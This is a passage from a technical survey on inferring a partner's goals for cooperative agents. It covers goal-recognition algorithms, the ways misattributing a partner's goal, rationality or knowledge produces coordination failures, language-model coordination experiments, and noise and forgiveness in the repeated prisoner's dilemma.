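Many practical recognisers estimate the cost of a plan without finding the plan. For each goal, Pereira's landmark recognisers check how many of its landmarks (the facts or actions it requires) the partner has already achieved. This takes very little time, but the observer learns little until the partner reaches a landmark.

Meneguzzi and colleagues use linear programming, which finds the lowest value of a sum under linear constraints. The program chooses how many times each action occurs, but not their order. The counts must include every observed action and meet conditions that hold for every real plan, such as containing the landmarks. The resulting total is never higher than the cost of the best real plan that fits the observations.

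Suppose the partner in the corridor has stepped towards the board. Any plan for the rack must include the five steps from the middle to the rack, so the landmark constraints and the observed step give a total of 6. The partner actually needs 7 steps, because it also has to step back. Using 6 instead of 7 in Ramírez and Geffner's formula lowers the board's posterior from 0.89 to 0.79. Adding a constraint that the partner must leave every cell it enters, except its destination, can correct the total.

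Meneguzzi and colleagues compared this method with landmarks and with Ramírez and Geffner's full planning on 12 standard domains. They scored each recogniser's agreement with a reference solution as the number of goals both selected divided by the number either selected, so 1 is a perfect score. The table gives results for optimal plans. In the noisy tests, they added random actions equal in number to about a fifth of the observations.

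| Measure | Full planning | Landmarks | Linear programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement, 10% of actions seen | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Agreement, all actions seen | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Average agreement | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Average agreement with noise | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Average time | 0.29 s | under 0.01 s | 0.63 s |

Landmarks were by far the fastest method but did badly when the observer saw few actions. Linear programming was the most accurate on average, and its advantage over full planning was much larger when the observations were noisy. Linear programming can allow for a given proportion of false observations, whereas full planning has to fit every observation.

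Linear programming was slower than full planning in Meneguzzi and colleagues' tables, although they say it was twice as fast. Linear programming took 0.63 seconds, but solving the program took only about 0.02 seconds of that, and most of the rest went on preparation, which better software might reduce. The test plans were also short, and full planning slowed from 0.18 to 0.48 seconds as the number of observations grew, while linear programming took about the same time throughout.

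The best method also depends on the domain. The blocks domain resembles the example above, with 20 candidate goals and about ten actions in an optimal plan. In this domain's hardest tests, with noise and inefficient plans, full planning was faster and more accurate than linear programming.

In a shared task, a fast answer can be worth more than an accurate one. A recogniser that immediately identifies the right end of the corridor 80% of the time is worth 8 points, while one that is always right but produces its result after the partner has arrived is worth the 7 points for waiting.

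### Sampling and learned recognisers

An observer can also save time by following only a sample of the partner's possible plans. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) assume that the partner plans a little way ahead, acts, and then plans again. Their observer keeps a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. After each action, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the action. It extends a plan only when the plan runs out, so it doesn't have to plan from the beginning after every observation. The observer can also recognise the goal of a partner whose plan fails because it didn't look far enough ahead.

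Sampling can't remove the difficulty in every case. Blokpoel points out that even approximating the most probable explanation is intractable in general. A small sample of guesses may also leave out the true goal, and reweighting those guesses can't add it.

Learned recognisers do most of the computation before they observe the partner. GRAQL, from 2022, learns the values of actions for each candidate goal and then compares the partner's actions with these values. GRNet, from 2023, trains a neural network to classify sequences of actions by goal. Neither needs to call a planner during observation. Training is worthwhile if the observer will see the same goals many times. For example, if training takes 200 minutes and saves ten seconds per episode, the time saved equals the training time after 1,200 episodes.

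MindZero applies the same idea to language models, which avoids delays like the 49 seconds per game step that o3 needed in Bortoletto and colleagues' experiments. Explicit hierarchical recognition is still slow, and the three-stage recogniser of 2026 takes 24 seconds per problem.

### The errors that shortcuts invite

Each of these ways to save time depends on an assumption, and the observer will make characteristic errors when the assumption is false.

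| Assumption | What it saves | Likely error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The partner has one goal at a time | Checking combinations of goals | Treating work on a second goal as a mistake or a change of mind |
| Only a few goals are possible | Planning for every other goal | Becoming confident in a listed goal when the true one is missing |
| Subtasks have a fixed order | Searching for ways to assign actions to subtasks | Rejecting the right task because the partner did its steps in another order |
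| Actions undo nothing | Planning the steps needed to restore what was lost | Underestimating the cost of a detour |
| Only the number of each action matters | Finding a workable order | Confusing washing the board before cutting chicken with washing it afterwards |
| Both agents see the same things | Planning for every sequence of private observations | Expecting the partner to react to something it can't see |
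| New situations resemble the training data | Planning during the task | Predicting old habits in an unfamiliar kitchen |

Some of these errors are easier to detect than others. If the partner takes the steps of a recipe in an unexpected order, a parser finds no explanation, and the observer can switch to a slower method. Wrongly assuming that the partner has a single goal is harder to detect, because Bayes' rule still gives probabilities that add up to one. The observer could check how well its best candidate predicts the partner's actions, and consider combinations of goals only when the fit is poor. With 20 goals, including pairs would increase the planner calls per update from 40 to 420, but only in those episodes.

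## How a wrong attribution becomes a coordination failure

A wrong belief about a partner lowers the team's score only if it changes what the observer does. Suppose the partner follows policy π but the observer expects policy π̂. Let U(x, π) be the team's score when the observer does x, and let BR(π) be the observer's best response to π, meaning the choice with the highest score. The wrong belief then costs

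U(BR(π), π) − U(BR(π̂), π).

A wrong attribution does no harm if the observer's choice is best for both the attributed goal and the real one. In *Who Needs to Know?*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023) call two partner policies strategically equivalent if they have the same best responses. A driver needs to know which side of the road other drivers use, but not where they are going. In the corridor, a partner who will chop carrots and one who will chop tomatoes are equivalent if the observer would bring out the same vegetables for both.

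Even an observer with a perfect model will sometimes fail, and only more evidence could prevent these failures. If it prepares vegetables after one step, it scores nothing in 12% of episodes, although acting is still the better choice on average.

### Seven kinds of error

The table lists the main errors and, for each, the way of representing goals most prone to it. These pairings are tendencies, since much depends on how a designer uses a formalism.

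| Error | Example | Most exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong goal from the candidate set | The observer expects the board, but the partner wants the rack | Reward functions, because many of them fit the same steps |
| True goal missing from the set | The partner wants something the observer has never considered | Logical goals, because designers usually list them one by one |
| Wrong β | The observer thinks an erratic partner is reliable | Reward functions inferred by inverse planning |
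| Right subtask, wrong task | The partner is chopping for soup, and the observer thinks it is for a salad | Task hierarchies with missing or badly weighted methods |
| Outdated goal | The partner has changed its mind | Commitments, because the observer expects them to last |
| Wrong theory-of-mind order | The observer reasons one level too deep | Nested models, such as interactive POMDPs |
| Observer's own view projected onto the partner | The observer forgets that the partner can't see into the next room | Direct prediction with no separate record of the partner's beliefs |

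Mistaking another agent's task is harmless as long as both tasks require the same help. A cook chopping a tomato needs a knife whether it is making salad or soup. The mistake becomes harmful when the observer prepares for the next step. In the earlier example, the observer used an approximation that overestimated the probability of salad, so it washed lettuce when it should have waited.

### A partner less reliable than expected

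Suppose the observer in the corridor assumes β = 1. After the partner takes one step towards the board, the observer thinks the board is its goal with probability 0.881, so it prepares vegetables and expects 8.8 points. But the partner is easily distracted. Its true β is 0.25, and its first step is in the right direction only 62% of the time. The correct posterior is therefore 0.622, and preparing vegetables earns 6.2 points on average, 0.8 less than waiting.

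The opposite mistake loses more points here. An observer that assumes β = 0.25 waits after one step, and if the partner's true β is 1, the observer earns 7 points instead of 8.8. The two observers disagree only while the partner is one cell from the middle. Both wait when the partner is in the middle, and both act when it is two cells away, because even the observer that assumes β = 0.25 then gives the nearer end a probability of 0.731.

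In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found instead that overestimating people's rationality (β) did much more harm than underestimating it. They simulated people who revealed their preferences in grid worlds by demonstrating a route, comparing two routes or stopping a robot. When the people were very erratic, a robot that assumed β = 1 learned much less than one that had estimated β from data.

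They explain that if the partner never makes mistakes, its true reward is among the best explanations whatever β the observer assumes. A higher assumed β makes the observer more confident. But if the partner makes a mistake, the likelihood of its true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In the corridor, a partner who wants the rack may take one step towards the board by mistake. Given its true goal, the likelihood of that step is 0.38 if the observer assumes β = 0.25, 0.12 at β = 1 and 0.00005 at β = 5.

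The result is different in the corridor because hesitating there loses points. If waiting were worth 8 points instead of 7, overestimating β would lose 1.8 points and underestimating it would lose 0.8. Erring towards a low β is therefore good advice only when caution loses few points.

Some partners don't fit any β, because their mistakes are systematic. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a short-sighted person who walks to a small reward nearby without noticing a larger one further off. An observer that expects noisy rationality concludes that the person values the two about equally. In the paper's simulations, using this wrong model did far more damage than the biases did when the robot knew about them. Ghosal and colleagues found that estimating β still helped with biased people. Their robot estimated it from 20 responses to goals it already knew.

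### A goal the observer has never considered

Now suppose the partner's goal is to mop up a spill in the cell next to the board, four steps from the middle. The observer still considers only the board and the rack as possible goals, with β = 1.

| Steps taken | Posterior for the board | Points the observer expects | Points vegetables earn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.881 | 8.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 9.8 | 0 |
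| 3 | 0.998 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 10.0 | 0 |

The observer grows more confident with every step, although it is wrong throughout and would have earned 7 points by waiting. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) explain that such an observer compares its hypotheses with one another but doesn't consider that all of them may be wrong. In one of their examples, a person pushes a robot's arm down to keep a cup close to the table. The robot has no concept of distance from the table, so it interprets the push as evidence about something else.

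Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate β along with the goal. If the person's actions look almost random under every candidate goal, the estimate of β falls and the robot gives their input less weight. Suppose the observer in the corridor starts out thinking that β is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The partner's straight walk to the spill looks purposeful, so after four steps the probability that β = 1 has risen to 0.83. This probability starts to fall only when the partner mops. If the partner mops by stepping back and forth between two cells, it drops below half after four such moves. After six, vegetables are worth an expected 6.3 points and the observer waits. An observer that fixed β at 1 would never decide to wait, because each step back cancels the evidence from a step forward.

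Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. A person may want something outside the robot's set of candidate goals and still behave in a way that one of those goals explains fairly well. A larger set makes this more likely.

Another option is to test the best hypothesis by itself. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, point out that a posterior only ranks types against each other. Their program simulates what the hypothesised partner would have done in the same situations, then compares scores for the simulated and real actions. It rejects the hypothesis if a difference that large would be unlikely by chance. The test was accurate and took little computation in their experiments, but it could not help here before the partner reached the spill, because until then the partner acts exactly as one heading for the board would.

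### A goal the partner has dropped

Suppose the partner does want the board, takes three steps towards it, and then decides to fetch a plate instead. The table compares an observer that assumes goals never change with one that allows a 10% chance of a change before each step. Both observers assume β = 1.

| Partner's position | Posterior for the board, fixed goal | Posterior for the board, changing goal |
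| --- | --- | --- |
| Three steps towards the board | 0.998 | 0.981 |
| One step back | 0.982 | 0.510 |
| Two steps back | 0.881 | 0.122 |
| Three steps back | 0.500 | 0.032 |

The observer that assumes a fixed goal prepares vegetables after each of the first two steps back and scores nothing either time. The other observer waits after one step back and prepares soup after two.

This flexibility lowers the observer's score when the partner's goal hasn't changed. If the partner still wants the board and has only taken one careless step back, choosing vegetables is worth 9.8 points, but the flexible observer waits and gets 7. A designer should therefore base the assumed rate of change on how often partners actually change their minds.

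### When wrong hypotheses do no harm

Albrecht and colleagues also asked when an observer can finish a task even if every partner type it considers is wrong. In their example, two agents repeatedly choose left or right, and the task ends when both choose the same side. The partner alternates, starting with left. The observer considers two types, one that always goes right and one that repeats left, right, right. Each predicts only about half the partner's moves over a long game. But both correctly predict right on the second move, so the observer finishes the task by then.

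If the observer instead believes that the partner alternates starting with right, it always picks the wrong side, though it expects every move to succeed. Albrecht and colleagues call a set of types critical if it can trap the observer in a loop like this, where the observer keeps taking actions it believes can complete the task when only other actions would.

The observer is compared with an informed agent that plans the same way but knows the partner's true type. The table gives sufficient conditions for four increasingly strong guarantees.

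| Guarantee | Sufficient condition |
| --- | --- |
| If the informed agent has a chance of finishing, so does the observer | The types are not critical, and the observer takes only actions that really could lead to finishing |
| If the informed agent is certain to finish, so is the observer | The types are not critical, and the observer enters only states the informed agent might enter |
| The observer is as likely to finish as the informed agent | The types are not critical, and the observer takes only actions the informed agent might take |
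| The observer is as likely to finish within any given time | The observer and the informed agent move between matching groups of states with the same probabilities |

The third guarantee is exact only if the agents don't prefer to finish sooner. The matching in the last row is called probabilistic bisimulation, and existing software can check for it.

None of these conditions requires the observer to predict its partner correctly. However, they concern only whether the team finishes, so they don't cover a task like the corridor, where the observer can always do something but may earn less than it could. Checking them also requires knowing the partner's true type. A designer can check them in advance with simulated partners, but an observer working with a stranger can't. Albrecht and colleagues suggest including a type that learns the partner's behaviour as the game goes on. In the left-right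 game, such a type would eventually learn that the partner starts with left, and the observer would escape the loop.

### Mistaking a literal partner for a teacher

An observer can also be wrong about whether its partner is trying to inform it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares a literal human, who just pursues a goal, with a teaching human, who chooses actions to inform a robot. The robot may expect either kind of human. Suppose it wants to know whether it may walk on the grass. When walking on the grass is allowed, a literal human uses the grass and the pavement equally often, while a teaching human always uses the grass to show that it is allowed. When walking on the grass is not allowed, both use the pavement.

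Now the human takes the pavement. With equal priors, a robot that expects a literal human assigns a probability of 1/3 to the grass being fine, while one that expects a teacher rules this out. A robot that wrongly expects a teacher may needlessly avoid the grass forever, whereas one that wrongly expects a literal human is only less certain than it could be.

Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in every game where the two players share a payoff U. Let H_L and H_T be the literal and teaching humans, and R_L and R_T the robots that expect them. Then

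U(H_T, R_T) ≥ U(H_T, R_L) ≥ U(H_L, R_L) ≥ U(H_L, R_T).

The proof takes three steps:

- R_T is the best response to H_T, so it does at least as well with a teacher as R_L does.
- By definition, a teaching human does at least as well with R_L as a literal human does.
- R_L is the best response to H_L, so it does at least as well with a literal human as R_T does.

Mistaking a literal partner for a teacher is therefore never better than taking a teacher literally, though it may be no worse. Sometimes the mistake does no harm. In the earlier paperclip game, the robot that expected a teacher ruled out the true θ of 0.47, but either robot would respond to two staples by making 90 more.

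Milli and Dragan checked the theory against data from 60 people who crossed grids with three colours of tile, each either safe or costly. Some were told that a learner would see their route and that they would share the learner's earnings. As predicted, robots inferred the tile values less accurately when they mistook literal people for teachers than when they made the opposite mistake. But even with people who were trying to teach, the robot that expected literal behaviour did slightly better than the one that expected teaching, though this difference was not statistically significant.

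One reason is that people don't all teach the way the model assumes. The literal model fitted 30% of the would-be teachers better than the teaching model did. In simulations with this mixture, the robot that expected a teacher fell to 90% accuracy, while the other robot's accuracy barely changed. This explains only part of the result, since 90% would still have been the better score. People must also depart from the teaching model in ways Milli and Dragan didn't identify.

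A robot with a model that predicts people's actions better can still be worse at inferring their goals. Milli and Dragan prove this with a small example, retold here with nine cooks who each take one ingredient. Of the three making salad, two take lettuce and one takes a tomato. Of the six making soup, two take tomatoes and four take onions. One model matches these frequencies exactly, so it gives a cook making either dish a one-third chance of taking a tomato. If the robot assumes that both dishes are equally common, seeing a cook take a tomato leaves the probability of soup at 1/2. Another model is right about salad but wrongly gives soup makers a two-thirds chance of taking a tomato. Under the same assumption, it puts the probability of soup after a tomato at 2/3, which is correct because two of the three cooks who took tomatoes are making soup. The model's error about ingredients happens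 to offset the error about how common the dishes are.

### Reasoning at the wrong depth

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested what happens when two language-model agents reason about each other to incompatible depths. An agent's depth of reasoning is called its order. Orders work like the levels of an interactive POMDP, so an order-1 agent expects an order-0 partner and an order-2 agent expects an order-1 partner. Two agents match if their orders differ by exactly one, because the higher-order agent is then right about its partner's order.

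In the simplest task, both agents choose A or B in each of 15 rounds and score 5 points if their choices differ, so the maximum is 75. They can't communicate, and they start from a round in which both made the same choice, say A. An order-0 agent expects no change and switches to B. An order-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A. An order-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches. Two order-1 agents therefore clash because both stay, and two order-0 agents, or an order-0 and an order-2 agent, clash because both switch.

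Mu and colleagues ran this game in two versions, one where agents saw their partner's last choice and another where they saw how often their partner had made each choice. They also tested agents in two grids, where the agents had to pass each other to reach their own targets, and in a symmetrical Overcooked kitchen. All the agents used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024. Each figure is an average over 30 runs, with a failed run counted as 30 steps in the grids and 100 in Overcooked.

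| Orders | Points, last choice seen | Points, counts seen | Steps, wide grid | Steps, narrow grid | Steps, Overcooked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 12 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 16 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 95.0 |
| 2 and 0 | 0 | 22 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 99.1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 23.4 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 12 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 75 | 6.0 | 8.1 | 44.2 |
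| 1 and 0 | 75 | 75 | 6.0 | 7.1 | 43.8 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 75 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 48.9 |
| 2 and 1 | 75 | 75 | 5.9 | 7.9 | 51.0 |

Matched pairs got every point, while mismatched pairs scored between 0 and 22, below the 37.5 that two agents choosing at random would have averaged. In the narrow grid, one agent has to back away from its target to let the other past, and mismatched pairs almost never did this in time.

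#### An agent that estimates its partner's order

Mu and colleagues then built an adaptive agent. At each step, it predicts what an order-0, order-1 and order-2 partner would do, chooses one prediction and responds to it. It then checks which predictions were right. They tried two rules for choosing. Under Follow-the-Leader, the agent uses the order whose predictions have been wrong least often so far. Under Hedge, it picks an order at random, and an order's probability of being picked shrinks each time its prediction is wrong.

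| Partner and rule | Points, last choice seen | Points, counts seen | Steps, wide grid | Steps, narrow grid | Steps, Overcooked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed order, Follow-the-Leader | 70–75 | 70–75 | 5.9–7.8 | 7.0–10.5 | 43.5–52.2 |
| Fixed order, Hedge | 70–73 | 70–73 | 6.0–8.2 | 8.1–10.1 | 46.0–57.6 |
| Copy of itself, Follow-the-Leader | 0 | 0 | 20.9 | 27.2 | 51.2 |
| Copy of itself, Hedge | 68 | 64 | 7.6 | 8.6 | 50.5 |

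With partners of a fixed order, the adaptive agent did nearly as well as a matched one. But it scored zero in the choice game when it used Follow-the-Leader and was paired with a copy of itself. The two copies see the same history and apply the same rule, so they change their estimates together and keep making the same choice. Hedge's random draws break this symmetry. In Overcooked, both rules worked when the agent was paired with a copy, perhaps because the cooks' positions and tasks soon differ.

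An agent can also cope with unfamiliar partners without estimating their order. When Mu and colleagues paired seven kinds of agent with each other in Overcooked, the adaptive agents averaged 48 and 49 steps, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning with a population of partners averaged 49.

The effect of mismatched orders weakened when Mu and colleagues added a third option to the choice game. Agents still scored when they chose differently, but now, whatever the partner chose, two of the three options would score. Mismatched pairs scored 35 to 66 points and matched pairs 47 to 74. When agents saw only the last choice, one matched pair, with orders 1 and 2, did worse than four of the five mismatched pairs. Mu and colleagues had also made the model's answers more random in this test, so the results don't show which change mattered more. Both probably help mismatched agents stop repeating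 the same clash. The experiments imposed the orders, so they don't show how often unconstrained agents would be mismatched.

### Assuming the partner sees what the observer sees

An observer may reason to a suitable depth and still give its partner the wrong knowledge. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested this with Schelling points, choices that stand out enough for people to settle on them without talking. Two copies of a language model each receive a profession and must pick the same word from a list of four. For a tailor and a surgeon, the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on what the players know:

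- If both know each other's profession, "stitches" suits them both.
- If only the tailor knows the other's profession, the surgeon has no reason to think of sewing, so both should pick "scalpel".
- If neither knows the other's profession, both should ignore their own and pick "bicycle".

Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models on ten word lists, with instructions that always stated who knew what. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only frontier model, chose the expected word almost every time when at least one player knew the other's profession. When only one player knew, most other models did so in only about 20% to 30% of games, usually because the informed player overlooked its partner's ignorance. When neither player knew, most models almost always failed without a hint to think about the other player's knowledge, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also struggled. With the hint, most models still succeeded in only 10%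 to 30% of games.

In games where neither player knew the other's profession, most failures involved egocentric projection, in which a model treats its own associations as obvious to everyone. For example, the surgeon picks "scalpel" because it comes to mind first, although the other player has no reason to think of surgery. In other games, a model correctly attributed knowledge to both players and still chose badly.

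The study has no human players for comparison, and another language model classified the errors. Many of the models were also small, so their low scores are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. Since any shared word wins, two agents with a convention such as "pick the first word alphabetically" could succeed without thinking about each other.

### Successful misunderstandings

Partners can get good results without understanding each other. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) simulated pairs of simple learning agents that took turns as sender and receiver. The sender sees a red or green light and sends a signal to the receiver, which can't see the light. The receiver then opens or closes a switch, which the sender can't see. Both gain 1 point if the action suits the light and lose 1 if it doesn't, but nobody tells them which action suits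 which light.

After 10,000 rounds, the pairs almost always earned the full point. Yet in about half of the rounds, the receiver did something other than what the sender would have done on hearing the same signal. Suppose red requires an open switch and green a closed one. Two agents, Ann and Bo, can succeed like this:

| Sender | Signal for red | Signal for green | What the receiver does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
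| Ann | "ba" | "du" | Bo opens on "ba" and closes on "du" |
| Bo | "du" | "ba" | Ann opens on "du" and closes on "ba" |

Every round succeeds, although Ann and Bo use the words in opposite ways. If Ann assumes that Bo understands "ba" as she does, she will wrongly conclude that red requires a closed switch, and she will never be able to detect the mistake from the rewards.

The problem appears when a third agent joins and hears Ann use "ba" for red and Bo use it for green. These agents learn one meaning for each signal rather than one for each speaker. After another 10,000 rounds, the average reward was only 0.80. Pairs that had understood each other adapted well to the newcomer, but pairs with opposite meanings often didn't.

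In experiments by Kondylidis and colleagues, three agents that all interacted from the start almost always developed shared meanings for their signals. The receiver did what the sender would have done in 98% of rounds, and rewards stayed near 1 when a fourth agent joined. If two agents both respond correctly to the third agent's signals, they must interpret those signals in the same way. The same holds whichever agent is the sender, so all three agree. When two of the three agents never interacted at first, rewards were nearly perfect, but they averaged only 0.71 after those two began to interact.

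These agents are far simpler than language models, which start with a shared language. But the same problem could arise with any convention that a pair develops privately, so changing partners occasionally is a better test of understanding than a long record of success with one partner.

### Finding out which error matters most

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of language-model coding agents that had to add different features to the same software. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent doing both jobs. The researchers read the records of 50 failures and assigned each a main cause. In 42%, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. Broken promises accounted for 32% and poor communication for 26%. With only 50 cases, each percentage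 is uncertain by about 12 to 14 points, so a larger sample could easily change the order.

*PARLEY* (2026) covers 1,621 failures by agents solving puzzles together. Coordination problems, such as losing track of the shared situation or sending unclear messages, made up 52.1% of them. The rest were failures to perceive the puzzle correctly or adapt to feedback. Neither study separates the seven errors in this section, because both classify what went wrong in the interaction rather than what each agent believed about its partner's goal.

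To measure the errors separately, researchers could record an observer's beliefs at every step, including its probabilities for each goal, its estimate of β and what it thinks its partner knows. After a failure, they would return to an earlier step, correct one belief and run the task again from there. The improvement in the score would show how much that error had lowered it. They would also need to correct beliefs in combination, since learning the true goal may not help an observer that is still wrong about what its partner sees. A run with every belief corrected would show how much of the loss comes from poor planning.

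The total damage from an error depends on how much it lowers the score and how often it occurs. In the corridor, the wrong β lowers the score by about 0.8 points per episode, and the unconsidered spill lowers it by 7. Goals missing from the observer's candidate set would therefore do as much damage as wrong values of β even if they were about nine times rarer. Most laboratory tasks can't show how often goals are missing, because the experimenters assign the partner's goal and include it in the candidate set. A study that measured this would have to let partners choose their own goals.

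## When accidents and conflicting orders are read as hostility

An agent can see exactly what its partner did and still be wrong about why. Suppose one cook takes a pan that the other was about to use. It may have picked up the wrong pan, been told to clear the stove, or wanted to get in the other cook's way. If the other cook retaliates against an accident or an order, it can start a quarrel that neither wanted.

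Game theorists have studied the first of these mistakes with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other scores 0. A player scores more in any single round by defecting, whatever the other does, but two players who keep cooperating score three times as much as two who keep defecting.

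The best-known strategy is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) restored the original code of all 63 entries and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the repeats.

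### One accidental defection

Those tournaments had no accidents. In the noisy version of the game, each move has a small chance of turning into its opposite, and the other player sees only the resulting move. Suppose A and B both play tit for tat, and A defects by accident in round 2.

| Round | A | B | A's points | B's points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
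| 2 | Defects by accident | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |

The players go on taking turns to retaliate, averaging 2.5 points each, until there is another accident. That accident is equally likely to turn a defection into cooperation, which restores peace, or cooperation into a defection, after which both defect in every round. A further accident then restarts the alternation. In the long run, the pair spends half its time alternating, a quarter cooperating and a quarter defecting, so each player's average score per round is

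½ · 2.5 + ¼ · 3 + ¼ · 1 = 2.25.

Rarer accidents make each phase longer but don't change these proportions. With an error rate of 1%, two players who always meant to cooperate would average 2.99. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that even the lowest levels of noise drastically reduce tit for tat's performance. Tit for tat has no beliefs about its partner's motives, but it responds to every defection as if it were deliberate.

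When Knight and colleagues added 1% noise to Axelrod's second tournament, the average rate of cooperation fell from 75% to 65% and the rankings changed substantially. One of the programs that overtook tit for tat plays much like it but has extra rules for escaping cycles of retaliation. The comparison is a little unfair to the original entrants, who might have added such rules if they had expected noise.

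### Generosity and contrition

Several strategies recover from accidents better than tit for tat:

- **Generous tit for tat** forgives some defections at random, here one in three.
- **Tit for two tats** retaliates only after two defections in a row.
- **Contrite tit for tat** accepts retaliation for its own accidental defection and doesn't hit back.
- **Pavlov** cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round, and otherwise defects.

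The table shows what happens after a single accident when both players use the same strategy. It also shows the average score of a partner who deliberately exploits the strategy, if there are no further accidents.

| Strategy | After one accident | Partner who always defects | Partner who defects every other round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tit for tat | Alternating retaliation | 1.00 | 2.50 |
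| Generous tit for tat | Two retaliations on average, then peace | 2.33 | 3.00 |
| Tit for two tats | Immediate peace | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Contrite tit for tat | One retaliation, then peace | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| Pavlov | One round of mutual defection, then peace | 3.00 | 2.25 |

A partner earns 3 points a round by cooperating, so exploiting generous tit for tat is worthwhile only if it earns more than that. If the strategy forgives a proportion g of defections, a partner who defects every other round averages (5 + 3g) / 2 points, which is more than 3 when g is above one third. Molander likewise found that some unconditional generosity can repair the damage from noise without encouraging exploitation.

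The best remedy depends on the other players. Wu and Axelrod (1995) found in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that generosity is highly effective when the others have not adapted to noise. Contrition works even better when they have, because it restores cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. They also found that Pavlov is not robust. It recovers well with a copy of itself, but a partner who always defects scores as much against it as a cooperator would, while Pavlov averages only half a point per round.

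These results also depend on the timing of the moves. Neill (2001) points out in *Optimality Under Noise* that if the players take turns instead of moving together, one accident between two tit-for-tat players leads to continuous mutual defection, and two Pavlov players no longer recover.

### Inferring whether a defection was deliberate

Generosity treats accidents and attacks alike. An observer could instead estimate which it has seen. Suppose it believes with probability 0.95 that its partner always means to cooperate, and otherwise that the partner always means to defect. If 10% of moves go wrong, the probability that a first defection was an accident is

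0.95 · 0.1 / (0.95 · 0.1 + 0.05 · 0.9) = 0.68.

After a second defection in a row, the probability that the partner is friendly falls to 0.19. With an error rate of only 1%, it falls to 0.16 after just one defection. A defection by a more reliable partner is therefore stronger evidence of hostility, because it is less likely to be an accident.

*Accident or Intention* (Au and Nau, 2006) describes a program that uses simple rules to judge whether a partner's unexpected move was an accident or a real change in behaviour. The program learns how its partner usually responds to each of the four possible outcomes of a round. If the partner departs from a well-established pattern, the program carries on as if nothing had changed and counts the violations. It treats the change as real only if the count passes a threshold, and one move that fits the old pattern resets the count.

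Au and Nau entered nine versions of their program in a 2005 competition with 165 programs. Games lasted 200 rounds, with 10% noise. At that level, a player's moves go wrong twice in a row at some point in 84% of games, so a program that forgives only isolated defections will often retaliate by mistake. Their best version came third, behind two programs that each had 19 others deliberately feeding it points. Tit for two tats came 30th and tit for tat 33rd. The table shows how these programs fared against the 105 entries that were not part of such teams. The average scores are calculated from the percentages.

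| Program | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the program defected | Both defected | Points per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tit for tat | 33% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 2.26 |
| Tit for two tats | 55% | 20% | 11% | 14% | 2.34 |
| Au and Nau's best | 54% | 15% | 13% | 19% | 2.46 |

Au and Nau's program cooperated about as often as tit for two tats did, but its partners exploited it less often. Contrition would have helped little in this competition, because programs couldn't detect when their own moves had gone wrong.

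Inferring intentions is riskier when both players do it. In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, Mahadew and Shock (2026) compared a learning agent that infers what its partner meant to do with a similar one that treats every move as intended. They ran 30 games of 5,000 rounds at each of six noise levels. With a tit-for-tat partner, the agent that inferred intentions did better until noise reached 25%, when the two did about equally well.

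At 5% noise, two copies of the inferring agent also cooperated more than two copies of the agent that took moves at face value. Between 10% and 15% noise, however, their cooperation rate collapsed to 25%, and they scored less than the agents that took moves at face value. Each accident makes one agent trust the other less, so it retaliates. That retaliation is real evidence of hostility, so the other agent's trust falls too. This can't happen with a tit-for-tat partner, because its strategy never changes.

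### People who can see each other's intentions

Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, tested how people play when they can see what their partner meant to do. Pairs of people played a prisoner's dilemma that had a seven-in-eight chance of continuing after each round. In two groups, each move had a one-in-eight chance of turning into its opposite. One of these groups saw both the move their partner intended and the move that resulted, while the other saw only the result. A third group played without accidents. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner either 3 or 8. The table shows how often people cooperated in their last four games.

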